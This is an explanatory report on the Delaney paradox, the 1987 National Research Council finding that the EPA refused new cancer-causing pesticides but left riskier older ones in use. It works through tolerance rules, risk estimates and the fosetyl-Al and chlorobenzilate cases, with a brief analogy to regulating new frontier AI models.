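# The Delaney paradox: how zero tolerance for new products can keep riskier old ones in use

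## How the Delaney Clause applied to pesticides

The Delaney paradox is the finding that a strict US rule against cancer-causing substances in food helped keep some of the riskier pesticides in use. It comes from *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), a National Research Council study commissioned by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The study found that the EPA was using the rule, the Delaney Clause of 1958, to refuse new pesticides but not to withdraw old ones, which preserved the market for older products that often posed more risk. Something similar could in principle happen with artificial intelligence. Suppose a government refused any new frontier model (an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time) in which testers found any risk of a specified kind, however small. People would still have the models already on the market, as well as open-weight models,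 whose trained parameters anyone can download and developers cannot recall. Whether such a rule would keep more dangerous models in use depends on whether the new ones are safer and on what people would use instead.

### Registration and tolerances

No one may sell a pesticide in the United States until the EPA has registered it under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide and Rodenticide Act of 1947. The EPA registers a pesticide separately for each crop, and the manufacturer has to supply the data. The test is whether that use would have "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". *Regulating Pesticides in Food* explains that the word "unreasonable" requires the EPA to weigh the pesticide's economic, social and environmental benefits against its risks to people and nature. A pesticide with a known hazard can therefore be registered if its benefits to farming are large enough. Before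 canceling a registration, the EPA also has to consider the effect on farm output and food prices.

A pesticide for food crops also needs tolerances, which are legal limits on its residue on each food. The EPA sets them under a different law, the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act. Food with more residue than the tolerance allows, or with any residue of a pesticide that has no tolerance, counts as "adulterated" and is illegal to sell. The EPA will not register a use on a food crop until every tolerance it requires is in place.

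Congress enacted section 408 of the food law in 1954 to cover raw crops. It requires the EPA to set each residue limit, or tolerance, at a level that protects public health, while considering the need for "an adequate, wholesome, and economical food supply". Benefits therefore count here too, although in practice the EPA seldom weighed them. For most pesticides it took the highest dose that had done no harm in the most sensitive animal study and divided it by a safety factor, typically 100. The EPA generally approved the tolerance if the most residue that people could in theory eat was below the resulting level.

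For oncogenic pesticides, meaning those that cause benign or malignant tumours in animals or people, the EPA estimated the cancer risk instead of looking for a safe dose. It extrapolated from tumours in heavily dosed animals to an upper limit on the chance that a person who ate the residues every day for life would get cancer. The committee reviewed the EPA's recent decisions and found that the agency rarely refused a raw-crop tolerance when this figure was below 1 in a million, and rarely granted one when it was above 1 in 10,000. Between those levels, the agency generally looked for ways to cut exposure, and weighed the benefits where it had the data.

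Section 409, which Congress added in 1958, governs food additives such as sweeteners and preservatives. An applicant must show with reasonable certainty that the additive will harm no one, and its benefits are not considered. The EPA had sometimes weighed benefits anyway, which the committee found hard to reconcile with the text. Section 409 also applied to pesticide residues in processed food, because the definition of "food additive" excluded residues on raw crops, which section 408 already covered, but not those in processed food. A trace of fungicide in tomato paste could therefore be a food additive in law, even though nobody had put it there on purpose.

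### The clause and the flow-through rule

The Delaney Clause is a proviso to section 409. Under the clause, no additive can count as safe "if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals that eat it, or if appropriate safety tests show that it causes cancer in either (U.S. Code, 2013). The clause sets no threshold of dose or risk and makes no exception for useful products. It is therefore a zero-tolerance rule, which requires a regulator to refuse a product on finding any risk of the named kind, however small the risk and whatever the benefits.

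Regulators could still judge whether a study was sound and what it means to "induce cancer". The EPA was strict on both points, so one properly conducted positive study was enough, and benign tumours could count. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applies section 409 to ordinary additives, generally looked for malignant tumours before acting on the clause alone.

The clause is named after James Delaney, a New York congressman who had led a two-year House investigation of chemicals in food. It was a late addition to the 1958 law. According to the legislative history in the National Research Council's report, the FDA opposed it, arguing that a general safety standard already covered cancer and that there was no need to single out one disease. The bill still lacked the clause when the House committee published its report on 28 July. By the time the bill reached the floor on 13 August,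 Delaney had persuaded the committee to add it, and the FDA's parent department had dropped its objection. The committee chairman's prepared remarks still described the bill without the clause.

Pesticides had little part in that argument. Many in Congress thought that farmers needed pesticides but that food companies could often do without additives, and they believed that the 1954 law had settled the pesticide question. They knew that processed food would carry some of the residue that section 408 allowed on the crop, so they added a rule to section 402, modelled on an existing FDA regulation. Under this "flow-through" rule, as lawyers call it, processed food was lawful without a section 409 tolerance if it met two conditions. The processor had to remove as much residue as good manufacturing practice allowed, and the ready-to-eat food could contain no more of it than the tolerance for the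 raw crop. A cancer-causing residue in processed food was therefore exempt from the Delaney Clause unless it exceeded the raw-crop limit.

Much then depended on how the EPA decided that a residue would exceed the limit. The agency set raw-crop tolerances from field trials designed to leave as much residue as normal farming could. An ordinary harvest often carried much less than its tolerance, so the residue might double in processing and still be under the limit. The EPA nevertheless asked whether processing raised the residue above the level in the unprocessed crop, reasoning that some crops might reach the factory with residues at or near the full limit. The EPA's *Request for Comment on Petition to Modify Policy on Pesticide Tolerances* (1993) mentions cases in which the agency had treated a rise of about 10 percent as enough. Food processors argued that this policy ignored the wording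 of section 402.

### One pesticide on tomatoes

A hypothetical fungicide shows how these rules worked together. Its maker wants to sell it for use on tomatoes. In field trials, the highest residue on the raw fruit is 2 parts per million. Mice fed the fungicide develop slightly more benign tumours than untreated mice, a statistically significant difference, and from this the EPA estimates that the added lifetime cancer risk to consumers is at most 1 in 10 million. The EPA rarely refused a raw-crop tolerance when the risk was below 1 in 1 million, so on these facts alone it would very probably grant a section 408 tolerance of 2 parts per million.

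But tomatoes also become paste, and a processing study shows that boiling them down triples the residue. The EPA works out the limit that the paste would need by multiplying the raw-crop tolerance by the concentration factor:

2 parts per million × 3 = 6 parts per million

Six is more than two, so the flow-through rule does not cover the paste, and the maker must ask for a section 409 tolerance. The EPA treated paste as a "ready-to-eat" food, so it looked at the residue in the paste itself, even though people dilute paste in sauces before they eat it. Since the fungicide caused tumours in mice, the Delaney Clause applies, and the EPA refuses the tolerance regardless of how large the risk is.

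The statute required the EPA to refuse only the section 409 tolerance for the processed food, and only once the agency had made its findings about tumours and concentration. But when the EPA could not grant a section 409 tolerance that a processed food needed, its own policy was generally to refuse the section 408 tolerance for the raw crop too. Otherwise, farmers could lawfully grow tomatoes that were then made into paste no one could lawfully sell. Under an EPA regulation, the missing tolerance also prevented registration, so farmers could not use the fungicide on any tomatoes, including those for salads, which the clause had never covered. If the processing study had shown no concentration, the same fungicide with the same mouse tumours would have gone to an ordinary risk assessment and probably passed.

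*Regulating Pesticides in Food* records that, under the Delaney Clause, the EPA refused the pesticide amitraz for apples but allowed it for pears, because it recognised no processed form of the pear. It also refused the insecticide permethrin for tomatoes, but made an exception for Florida, where 98 percent of the crop went to the fresh market, provided that growers there sent no surplus for processing. Amitraz better illustrates what the clause added, because its estimated risk was about 1 in a million. The estimated risk from permethrin on tomatoes was around 1 in 10,000, high enough that the EPA might have refused it even without the clause.

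### Why older pesticides stayed on sale

The EPA could apply the clause to a pesticide only after finding that the substance caused tumours and that its residue concentrated in some processed food. A company had to submit studies on both questions before it could sell a new pesticide. Older pesticides had received their tolerances on much less evidence. According to *Regulating Pesticides in Food*, pesticides that reached the market before 1972 had generally not been adequately tested for cancer, and little was known about whether their residues concentrated. In 1981 the EPA began to call in the missing toxicity data, which it expected to have for nearly all food pesticides by 1990. Residue studies came in more slowly, and at the time of that report the agency had complete residue data for fewer than a quarter of the pesticides used on food.

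The EPA had by then determined or suspected that 53 of the 289 pesticides in use on food were oncogenic. Those 53 had 2,525 tolerances for raw crops and 31 for processed foods, and the EPA had not used the Delaney Clause to revoke any of them. The National Research Council reported that in most cases the EPA cited a lack of acceptable data on tumours or on concentration. This was a fair reason for many of the raw-crop tolerances, since no one had done the processing studies. It is less persuasive for the 31 processed-food tolerances, because a pesticide normally needed one only if its residue concentrated during processing. The Council's committee thought that all 31 appeared to conflict with the clause.

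The EPA was less flexible with new pesticides. From 1978, when Congress tightened the data requirements, it turned down every application for a section 409 tolerance in which the active ingredient was oncogenic. It was more lenient where the tumours came from an impurity or a breakdown product. When asked for decisions that had cited the clause, the EPA named only six, three of which were refusals in whole or in part. The committee believed that the clause had a larger effect than this, because most companies withdrew an application or never filed it once their tests showed tumours. They had to pay the fee whatever the EPA decided.

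The committee found no clear legal basis for treating residues of old and new pesticides differently. The Delaney Clause applies to an additive whatever its age, and the pesticide statute required the EPA to re-register old products on current scientific standards. One possible exception was for residues that the government had approved before 1958, but the committee looked for tolerances of that kind, found none, and thought that very few residues could qualify. The difference arose from practice, as a form of grandfathering, in which products already on the market continue under weaker requirements than new ones. An old pesticide stayed on sale until the EPA acted, even if it raised an unanswered question that would have kept a new one off the market.

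The committee worried about displacement, in which one product takes over another's use. *Regulating Pesticides in Food* gives the example of two apple pesticides, X and Y, that work about equally well. Y is the weaker oncogen, but it concentrates slightly in processing and X does not. The clause could force the EPA to cancel Y, X would take over its sales, and the cancer risk to consumers would rise. Displacement can therefore occur between two products already on the market, as in this example. But the committee thought the clause could also block a new pesticide that was only weakly oncogenic and would have replaced stronger oncogens, and it wrote that the EPA had such cases pending. It estimated that about 90 percent of the dietary cancer risk from pesticides came from tolerances granted before 1978.

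Each time the EPA refused a weakly oncogenic new pesticide, it also became harder to remove the more dangerous one that the new product might have replaced. When the agency considers cancelling a registration, it has to weigh the pesticide's benefits, which look larger if farmers have no good substitute.

### Two meanings of "Delaney paradox"

Some authors use "Delaney paradox" to mean the conflict between the legal standards for raw and processed food. The EPA could weigh the benefits of a cancer-causing pesticide on a tomato but not in tomato paste. *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Turner, 1998) traces that usage to an EPA notice of October 1988. Turner, a lawyer who defended the clause, was writing after Congress took pesticide residues out of it in 1996. He argues that there was no real conflict, since the flow-through rule gave raw and processed food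 the same limit.

This report uses "Delaney paradox" to mean that applying the clause to new pesticides but not to old ones kept riskier pesticides in use. *Regulating Pesticides in Food* reports that EPA officials, when explaining why they wanted the study, warned that strict adherence to the clause for new tolerances could stop lower-risk pesticides from replacing older and potentially more hazardous ones. The committee objected both to this inconsistency and to the one between raw and processed food, but fixing one would not have fixed the other. Congress could have ended the conflict between raw and processed food by extending the ban to all food, but old pesticides would still have kept their market if the EPA had continued to enforce the ban only against new ones.

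## The 1987 estimates of risk from old and new pesticides

In February 1985, the EPA asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, to examine how the Delaney Clause affected pesticide tolerances. The agency had a fairly clear policy for new pesticides but not for old ones, and several reports had criticised that gap. It had also called for missing data on older products, and expected to receive 40 to 50 new cancer studies a year from 1987 to 1989. If many of these found tumours, the EPA would have to decide whether to enforce the clause against pesticides that farmers already relied on.

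The Council appointed a committee of 17, most of them academics. Three members were current or retired employees of pesticide manufacturers. The EPA funded the research, and *Regulating Pesticides in Food* lists several pesticide companies among the funders of the published volume. They included Rhône-Poulenc, whose new fungicide the EPA had refused under the clause, and Rohm and Haas, which made some of the older fungicides, so the industry had interests on both sides. The committee reviewed the law, built a database of estimated cancer risks from pesticides in food, and used the database to compare four possible rules.

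### From 53 pesticides to 28

The committee started from the EPA's list of 53 known or suspected oncogens, which the agency had sent to the California congressman Henry Waxman in October 1985. It treated the suspected oncogens as oncogens, as the EPA did when making decisions, and did not review the animal studies behind the list.

To estimate risks, the committee also needed to know how potent each pesticide was. The EPA could supply potency figures for only 30 of the 53, according to the National Academies' *Estimates of Dietary Oncogenic Risks*, the study's chapter on the calculations. The committee left out the herbicide asulam because it had no food tolerances. It also left out daminozide, sold as Alar and used on apples and peanuts, because it is a plant growth regulator and the analysis covered only herbicides, insecticides and fungicides. The remaining 28 pesticides were 10 herbicides,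 7 insecticides and 11 fungicides.

The committee's estimates left out daminozide, which had been on the market since 1967. A separate list in the same chapter gives its estimated cancer risk as about 8 in 1,000, more than the committee's total for the other 28 pesticides combined. The estimates also left out twelve insecticides, although five of them had already lost most of their uses. The list of 53 was probably also too short. When the EPA reviewed its files on 115 older food pesticides, it found complete cancer data for only 23 percent and no adequate data for 36 percent. Most of these gaps concerned old products, so filling them would probably have increased the old products' share of the risk.

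### How the committee calculated risk

The committee used the EPA's formula:

lifetime cancer risk = amount of food eaten × residue in the food × potency

The EPA estimated a pesticide's potency, written Q*, by extrapolating from heavily dosed rats and mice to the much smaller doses in human food. Q* is the slope of the resulting line, which is the added chance of a tumour for each milligram of pesticide eaten per kilogram of body weight per day. The EPA used the upper 95 percent confidence limit of the slope rather than its most likely value, so that any error would be more likely to overstate the danger than understate it.

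The committee estimated the average American diet from a national survey that the Department of Agriculture had carried out in 1977 and 1978. Because it had very few measurements of actual residues, it assumed that every food contained as much of each pesticide as the tolerance allowed, that farmers treated every acre of a crop with every pesticide permitted on it, and that people ate these residues for 70 years. If a processed food had no tolerance of its own, the committee assumed it contained the same residue as the raw crop.

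Captan, a fungicide that received its first tolerance in 1955, shows how the calculation worked. Its tolerance on apples was 25 parts per million, or 25 milligrams per kilogram of fruit. The committee's result implies that a person weighing 60 kilograms eats about 44 grams of apples a day, including juice and sauce. The steps are then:

0.044 kg of apples × 25 mg per kg = 1.1 mg of captan a day

1.1 mg ÷ 60 kg of body weight = 0.0183 mg per kg

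0.0183 × 0.0023 (the Q* of captan) = 0.000042

The estimated risk from captan on apples is therefore 42 in a million, or about 1 in 24,000. For all the foods on which the EPA allowed captan, the committee estimated a daily exposure of 0.206 milligrams per kilogram and a risk of about 1 in 2,100. For comparison, an American's lifetime risk of cancer from all causes was about 1 in 4.

### Where the risk came from

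The estimates for the 28 pesticides add up to 5.84 in 1,000. The committee warned that this total does not represent anyone's actual risk and used it only as a baseline for comparing rules. Fungicides accounted for 59 percent of it, herbicides for 27 percent and insecticides for 14 percent. The National Academies' *Comparing the Impact of the Scenarios*, a later chapter of the study, reports that fungicides made up only about 7 percent of pesticide sales, or $269 million in 1985. About 90 percent of the fungicides used in farming caused tumours in animals, and growers applied them mainly to fruit and vegetables. No single fungicide dominated, and many could replace one another. By contrast, nearly all of the herbicide risk came from one product, linuron, which made up about a quarter of the total for all 28 pesticides.

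The best-known figure from the committee is that about 90 percent of the estimated risk came from tolerances granted before 1978, but this counts only the risk from tolerances the committee could date. Tolerances of unknown date accounted for about a tenth of the total risk, and if all of them were granted in 1978 or later, the pre-1978 share would be 81 percent. The breakdown by date also seems to have swapped the labels for fungicides and herbicides, because the percentages work only with the labels switched. This does not affect the overall share.

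A high figure was to be expected, since 22 of the 28 pesticides had received their first tolerance before 1978. But the older pesticides also tended to have higher individual estimates. The estimated risk was above 1 in 100,000 for 17 of the 22 older pesticides and for only one of the six newer ones, the insecticide permethrin. This was partly because the older products had had time to gain more uses. The EPA allowed captan, an older pesticide, on about 80 foods, while the five newer pesticides other than permethrin had between 1 and 18 food uses each.

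The National Academies chapter gives two reasons why so little of the risk came from recent tolerances. The few oncogenic pesticides registered since 1978 were generally less risky than older ones, and the EPA had applied the Delaney Clause strictly to new products. The 90 percent figure cannot show how much each factor contributed.

The evidence for the second reason was that the EPA had used the Delaney Clause only against new uses, whose estimated risks ranged from 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 100 million. *Regulating Pesticides in Food* described the Delaney paradox by saying that this had "the effect of preserving the market share for, and continuous dietary exposure to," pesticides with relatively greater cancer risks. The committee did not estimate how much of the older products' market the refused pesticides would have taken, or how much the total cancer risk would then have fallen.

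### Four possible rules

The committee then asked what would happen if the EPA applied a single rule to all existing tolerances for oncogenic pesticides. It examined four possible rules, which it called scenarios.

| Scenario | Rule | Estimated risk removed | Tolerances revoked | Crops affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero risk for all food: no oncogenic pesticide on any raw or processed food | 100% | 100% | 186 |
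| 2 | Zero risk for processed food: if an oncogenic residue is present, the raw crop loses its tolerance too | 55% | 51% | 38 |
| 3 | One in a million for all food: a pesticide loses its tolerances on a crop if the combined risk from raw and processed forms is higher | 98% | 32% | 68 |
| 4 | One in a million for processed food: if the risk from processed forms is higher, the raw crop loses its tolerance too | 36% | 12% | 14 |

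The figures for tolerances and crops are only roughly comparable across scenarios, because the first two scenarios cover the longer list of oncogenic pesticides and the last two cover only the 28 with risk estimates. The counts of tolerances also include processed foods for which the EPA's database contains only an assumed residue.

Scenario 2 is the closest to the Delaney Clause but stricter, because it bans any oncogenic residue in processed food, not just residues above the raw-crop limit. Its result is therefore close to the most the clause could have achieved, even if the EPA had fully enforced it against old pesticides.

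That maximum was only 55 percent because the rule did not cover foods that, according to the EPA, had no processed form. About 20 percent of the total risk came from processed foods, 35 percent from the raw forms of the same crops, and the remaining 45 percent from the foods that were not covered. These included many fruits and vegetables, and all meat, milk and poultry. The agency classed salami and cheese as raw products, and it recognised no processed form of the raspberry, although people make jam from it.

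Under these definitions, scenario 2 would have removed only 36 percent of the estimated risk from linuron, the most worrying pesticide on the list, because about half of that risk came from beef and pork. The herbicide glyphosate had an estimated risk of about 1 in 4 million from all foods together, yet scenario 2 would have revoked many of its tolerances because some of those foods had processed forms.

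Scenario 3 removed far more risk with fewer revocations because most of the risk came from a small number of uses. Ten pesticides on 15 foods accounted for nearly 80 percent of it. A limit of one in a million removes such uses and leaves the rest. On cotton, for example, a single insecticide, chlordimeform, accounted for 99 percent of the estimated risk but only 9 percent of treatments, measured by acres sprayed and how often. Scenario 3 would have ended its use on cotton and kept the other insecticides. Scenario 2 would have removed every oncogenic insecticide, and with them about 80 percent of all treatments, for almost no further reduction in risk. Across all crops, the 68 percent of tolerances that survived scenario 3 carried only about 2 percent of the estimated risk.

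The 32 percent figure includes only the first round of revocations. On potatoes, scenario 3 would at first have banned one fungicide, mancozeb. The National Academies chapter predicts that growers would then have turned to other oncogenic fungicides. As growers used more of each one, its risk would also have passed one in a million, until they had probably lost them all. The committee expected similar chains of revocations on tomatoes and apples.

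Scenario 1, a ban on all oncogenic pesticides in all food, removed all of the estimated risk and would have done so under any measure of risk. The study is therefore evidence only against applying a zero standard unevenly. A complete ban would leave no older oncogen on the market to benefit from the refusal of a new one. The committee acknowledged this but objected on practical grounds. The ban would have removed products that accounted for 90 percent of spending on fungicides, and growers in humid regions such as the Southeast had no adequate alternatives for controlling some plant diseases. It would also have covered only the pesticides the EPA had identified as oncogenic. Since many older products lacked good cancer studies, some growers could have switched to pesticides with undiscovered dangers.

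All four scenarios apply a rule to pesticides already on sale. The committee did not estimate their effect on products still waiting for approval, so the scenarios do not measure the Delaney paradox itself. The contrast between 98 and 55 percent supports an argument about how to regulate old pesticides, but it does not show how much harm the EPA caused by refusing new ones.

The committee recommended that the EPA apply the same standard to old and new pesticides, and to raw and processed food. It thought that concentrating on new products had been reasonable when pesticide regulation began, but that there was no longer a good case for it. It saw merit in a negligible-risk standard, which in this case meant allowing risks below one in a million, because the EPA could then approve a slightly oncogenic new pesticide that would displace a more dangerous one. But *Regulating Pesticides in Food*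 makes clear that the committee would endorse such a standard only if it covered all pesticides and all forms of food. The committee also advised the EPA to consider all the oncogenic pesticides used on a crop together, since banning one fungicide could lead growers to use a worse one.

### How reliable the estimates were

The assumption that every residue was at the legal limit could produce very large errors. For captan on apples, the limit was 25 parts per million, but the highest residue found in surveys of food on sale was 0.08. Using 0.08 in the calculation above reduces the estimated risk by a factor of about 300, from 42 in a million to about 0.13 in a million, or 1 in 7 million. An appendix to *Regulating Pesticides in Food* puts the possible error at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but the two residue figures do not support so large a number on their own.

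The EPA had made a similar comparison for captan on all foods. It estimated a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 with residues at the legal limit, and between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million with residues from the food surveys. The survey-based estimates may be too low, because the surveys mixed treated and untreated food and did not record how often farmers had used captan. Two of the surveys also came from captan's manufacturers, Chevron and Stauffer.

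Captan may have been an extreme case. The EPA's estimates for benomyl and for the EBDCs, a group of older fungicides that includes mancozeb, fell only about tenfold when it used more realistic residues. Assuming that growers treated every acre also inflated the estimates. When the committee counted only the acres that growers actually treated, its estimate fell by a factor of seven for apple fungicides and ten for tomato fungicides. These adjusted figures are national averages, though, and may understate how much residue people ate in regions where growers sprayed more.

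Other errors made the estimates too low. The committee expected many residues to concentrate during processing, but it assumed that they did not in most processed foods because nobody had done the studies. For tomatoes, it calculated that if the raw crop carried the full legal residue and processing concentrated it tenfold, the estimated risk from fungicides would more than quadruple. If raw tomatoes carried only a tenth of the legal residue, with the same concentration, the estimate would fall only to about half its original level. The committee also left out pesticides in drinking water and any effects of eating several pesticides together.

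The potency figures were uncertain too. EPA scientists had calculated them without formal peer review. For some pesticides, the upper limit that the EPA used was several orders of magnitude above the most likely value. The committee said that the estimates for linuron and permethrin, in particular, would probably change after a fuller review of the evidence. The EPA classed both as only "possible" human carcinogens.

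Doubts about those two pesticides barely weaken the finding that most of the risk came from old tolerances. Linuron was an old product, and leaving it out lowers the share of risk from old tolerances only from about 90 to 87 percent. Leaving out both pesticides raises that share to about 98 percent, because permethrin accounted for most of the risk from tolerances granted since 1978.

A more serious problem is that old tolerances matched actual residues less closely than new ones did. The National Academies chapter notes that the EPA and its predecessors had set the limits for most oncogenic fungicides without modern residue data, and generally well above actual residues. Newer tolerances tended to be closer. The method therefore probably exaggerated the risk from old pesticides more than the risk from new ones. If it exaggerated the risk ten times more for every old pesticide than for new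 ones, the old pesticides' share of the total would fall from 90 percent to about half. Captan shows that an error this large was possible for a single pesticide, but the committee lacked the data to tell whether it was typical.

The committee was also too confident that scenario 3, a one-in-a-million standard for all food, would always reduce risk by more than scenario 2, a zero standard for processed food. If every estimate was about 300 times too high, as the estimate for captan on apples may have been, at most three uses would exceed one in a million: linuron on beef, linuron on potatoes, and the fungicide captafol on tomatoes. Scenario 3 would then remove only about a fifth of the risk, while scenario 2, which does not depend on the size of the risk, would still remove 55 percent. The difference would matter much less, however, because the total risk from all 28 pesticides would be only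 about 19 in a million. A smaller, more typical error would change the comparison less.

The committee also lacked a proper measure of benefits. It used farmers' spending on each pesticide and the acres they treated, but admitted that it should have compared each product with the next best way of controlling the same pest. A farmer who can switch to an equally good product at the same price loses very little, even if the first one sold well. The 98 percent reduction assumes that the EPA would revoke every tolerance above the limit, whatever the cost to farmers. If the agency had weighed the benefits, as it normally did when cancelling a registration, it would probably have kept some of the riskier uses.

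These errors do not affect the evidence that the EPA had refused new pesticides under the clause and left old ones alone, because that evidence comes from the agency's decisions, not the risk model. They also do not change the fact that a rule limited to processed food and its parent crops cannot control residues on other foods. But showing that the refusals kept riskier products in use requires comparing each refused pesticide with the one farmers used instead, and even a reliable figure for the old products' share of the total risk would not provide that comparison.

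## Fosetyl-Al, chlorobenzilate and benomyl

The committee compared one refused pesticide, fosetyl-Al, with the products farmers were already using. The French company Rhône-Poulenc wanted to sell this fungicide to American hop growers. An appendix to *Regulating Pesticides in Food* gives fosetyl-Al's estimated risk alongside that of the older fungicides used on hops. The appendix also covers chlorobenzilate, an old pesticide that stayed in use on citrus despite a similar legal problem, and benomyl, an old fungicide whose removal could have made food riskier.

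### A new fungicide refused for hops

Fosetyl-Al is a fungicide that controls downy mildew and several other plant diseases. It is systemic, meaning it moves through the plant's tissues. European growers had used it since 1978, but by 1987 its only registered food use in the United States was on pineapples. In 1983 Rhône-Poulenc applied for tolerances on hops, proposing 10 parts per million for green hops and 15 for dried. Because drying concentrated the residue, dried hops needed a section 409 tolerance. The EPA cited the Delaney Clause and refused the tolerances for both forms.

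The evidence that fosetyl-Al caused tumours came from a single long-term feeding study. Animals on the highest dose, about 35,000 parts per million of their food, had significantly more tumours than untreated animals. The EPA considered the tumours at 8,000 parts per million of "questionable significance" and would not have called the fungicide oncogenic on those alone. The top dose was so large because, under EPA guidelines, companies were to test the highest dose animals could tolerate, and fosetyl-Al has very little immediate toxicity.

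The EPA estimated the cancer risk from fosetyl-Al on hops at 1 in 100 million or less. The older EBDCs, the most widely used fungicides on hops, had an estimated risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, at least 1,000 times as high. The committee thought that if fosetyl-Al had taken any of the EBDCs' market, it might have reduced people's exposure to the more dangerous residues.

The size of the risk did not decide such cases. The EPA approved the herbicide dicamba for sugarcane, although it estimated the risk from a cancer-causing impurity in the molasses at up to 2.9 in 100 million, more than the figure for fosetyl-Al. Because the tumours came from the impurity and not from dicamba itself, the EPA could borrow an FDA policy and assess the risk under the general safety standard. The committee suspected that the EPA also wanted a replacement for 2,4,5-T, a herbicide the agency had suspended.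 Approving dicamba gave farmers a less risky alternative, but the EPA had no comparable legal way to approve fosetyl-Al.

Thorough testing could also count against a new product. EPA staff told the committee that the data on fosetyl-Al were complete and of such high quality that they might be hurting its chances. Unusually detailed studies of how animals metabolise the insecticide thiodicarb found acetamide, a breakdown product that causes liver tumours in rats at high doses. The EPA at first refused tolerances for thiodicarb on cotton and soybeans, and granted them only in 1985. Thiodicarb soon breaks down into methomyl, which was also a registered pesticide and very probably produced acetamide too. But studies of methomyl had not detected any acetamide, so the EPA never treated methomyl as an oncogen.

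The EPA later became less concerned about fosetyl-Al. An EPA fact sheet classed it as a "possible human carcinogen" but called the risk from food very low. The EPA's *Fosetyl-Al; Pesticide Tolerance* (1999) concluded that the fungicide was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to people. Rats had developed tumours only at extremely high doses, and mice had developed none. The lowest dose that produced tumours was about 1,500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, roughly 20,000 times the EPA's estimate of what the average American would eat. That estimate was itself high, because it assumed that growers treated every acre and that all residues were at the legal limit.

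The same 1999 rule set limits for bananas, grapes, blueberries and macadamia nuts, and fosetyl-Al already had limits of up to 100 parts per million on leafy vegetables. A later EPA rule raised the limit for citrus from 0.5 to 5 parts per million. International reviewers agree that the fungicide can cause cancer in rats. FAO's *Fosetyl Aluminium* reports bladder cancers at 30,000 parts per million, along with bladder stones and inflammation, but no adverse effects at 8,000. (The 1987 case study says the tumours were in the kidney, which is probably a mistake, since the EPA also places them in the bladder.)

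These later findings make the refusal look worse as a health decision, because the risk it avoided may have been close to zero. But they do not show that the EPA misapplied the clause, since fosetyl-Al still caused cancer in rats. By 1999 the agency could approve fosetyl-Al based on the expected risk to people, because the clause no longer covered pesticide residues.

### An old miticide kept on citrus

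Chlorobenzilate is a mite-killing pesticide first registered in 1956. In 1976 the EPA began a special review after a study found liver tumours in male mice, and a National Cancer Institute study also found tumours. In 1979 the agency moved to cancel every use except on citrus in Florida, Texas, California and Arizona. Citrus growers continued to apply about 1.5 million pounds a year.

While reviewing chlorobenzilate again for a report completed in 1984, the EPA learned that the pesticide's residue concentrated fivefold in citrus oil. The tolerance for the fruit was 5 parts per million, so fruit at the limit could produce oil with 25 parts per million. By the reasoning the EPA had applied to hops, the oil needed a section 409 tolerance that the Delaney clause forbade, and the fruit should have lost its tolerance too. The agency neither issued a tolerance for the oil nor withdrew the one for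 the fruit. It argued that it could not estimate the risk from the available data because chlorobenzilate was such a weak oncogen and people ate so little citrus oil.

That may have been a sensible view of the danger, but the EPA could have said much the same about fosetyl-Al, another weak oncogen on a crop that people consume in small amounts. The committee wrote in its case study that the EPA would most likely have refused both tolerances for a new product with chlorobenzilate's record. It also noted that the EPA had left the citrus tolerance for dicofol, another old miticide, unchanged for the same reason. In practice, the agency accepted very small risks from old products but not from new ones.

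It is also unclear whether citrus growers needed chlorobenzilate. The EPA had estimated that cancelling it would cost them $57 million. In 1980, the National Research Council had put the cost at no more than $3 million, with little or no loss of yield or quality. Chlorobenzilate is good evidence of grandfathering but not of displacement, because the case study mentions no safer new miticide that the EPA had refused for citrus.

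### When a refusal raises total risk

Whether refusing a new product raises or lowers total risk depends on the risks from the new and old products and on how much more of the old one people use as a result. Suppose the EPA refuses a new fungicide that growers would have used on N acres. Let r_new and r_old be the risks per acre treated with the new and old products. For each of the N acres, growers treat s more acres with the old product than they would have if the EPA had approved the new one. If they replace the new product with the old one acre for acre, s is 1. If they leave the crop untreated, or would have used the new product in addition to the old one, s is 0.

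Approval would have added N × r_new to total risk. Refusal adds N × s × r_old instead. The difference is:

change in risk caused by refusal = N × (s × r_old − r_new)

Refusal therefore raises total risk when:

s × r_old > r_new

In other words, s must be greater than r_new divided by r_old, so a refusal can do harm even if few people turn to the old product, as long as that product is much more dangerous. The calculation assumes that risk rises in proportion to use, as the committee's risk formula did.

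Fosetyl-Al on hops satisfies the condition easily. Take the whole hop crop as the unit, with r_new at 1 in 100 million and r_old at the lower of the two EBDC estimates, 1 in 100,000. If every grower who would have used fosetyl-Al used EBDCs instead, s is 1 and the refusal adds:

0.00001 − 0.00000001 = 0.00000999

This is an extra risk of about 10 in a million. The break-even value of s is only 0.001, so the refusal does harm if it keeps EBDCs on more than one acre for every 1,000 acres of fosetyl-Al it prevents. Even if the EBDC estimate was ten times too high, the break-even value is only 0.01.

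The size of the effect is much harder to estimate. Rhône-Poulenc expected fosetyl-Al to become a major product in the United States. But EBDCs were cheap and controlled a wide range of diseases, and fungi had not yet developed resistance to them. The clause did not block metalaxyl, another new systemic fungicide, because the EPA decided in 1986, after some internal disagreement, that it was not oncogenic. The committee still expected metalaxyl to supplement the older fungicides on most crops rather than replace them, unless the EPA took the older ones off the market. If fosetyl-Al had replaced EBDCs on only a tenth of the acres where growers used it, the refusal would have added a risk of about 1 in a million. Even the figure of 10 in a million is less than 0.2 percent of the committee's total for the 28 pesticides. The fosetyl-Al case shows that the Delaney paradox could occur, but not that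 it accounted for much of the cancer risk from pesticides.

The condition fails if the EPA treats chlorobenzilate as a new product and refuses it. *Regulating Pesticides in Food* gives its estimated dietary risk as between 0.4 and 2.1 in a million. Its main alternatives on citrus were sulfur, dicofol and two older insecticides, ethion and carbophenthion. Apart from dicofol, none of these had shown any evidence of causing tumours, although the EPA was still reviewing them. Suppose growers switch to ethion, whose cancer risk is taken as zero. Using the higher estimate for chlorobenzilate, the change is:

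(1 × 0) − 0.0000021 = −0.0000021

The refusal reduces cancer risk by about 2 in a million, whatever the value of s. It could still be a bad decision, because ethion and carbophenthion are potent organophosphates that pose other dangers to the people who spray them and to the environment. The condition can guide policy only if r includes all the important harms, but the Delaney Clause covered only cancer.

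Permethrin on tomatoes, a new product with a high estimated risk, is a less clear case. Refusing it would have raised cancer risk only if the alternatives growers used were even riskier or had to be used in much larger amounts. The committee gave no risk figures for those alternatives.

### What would have happened if the EPA had banned benomyl

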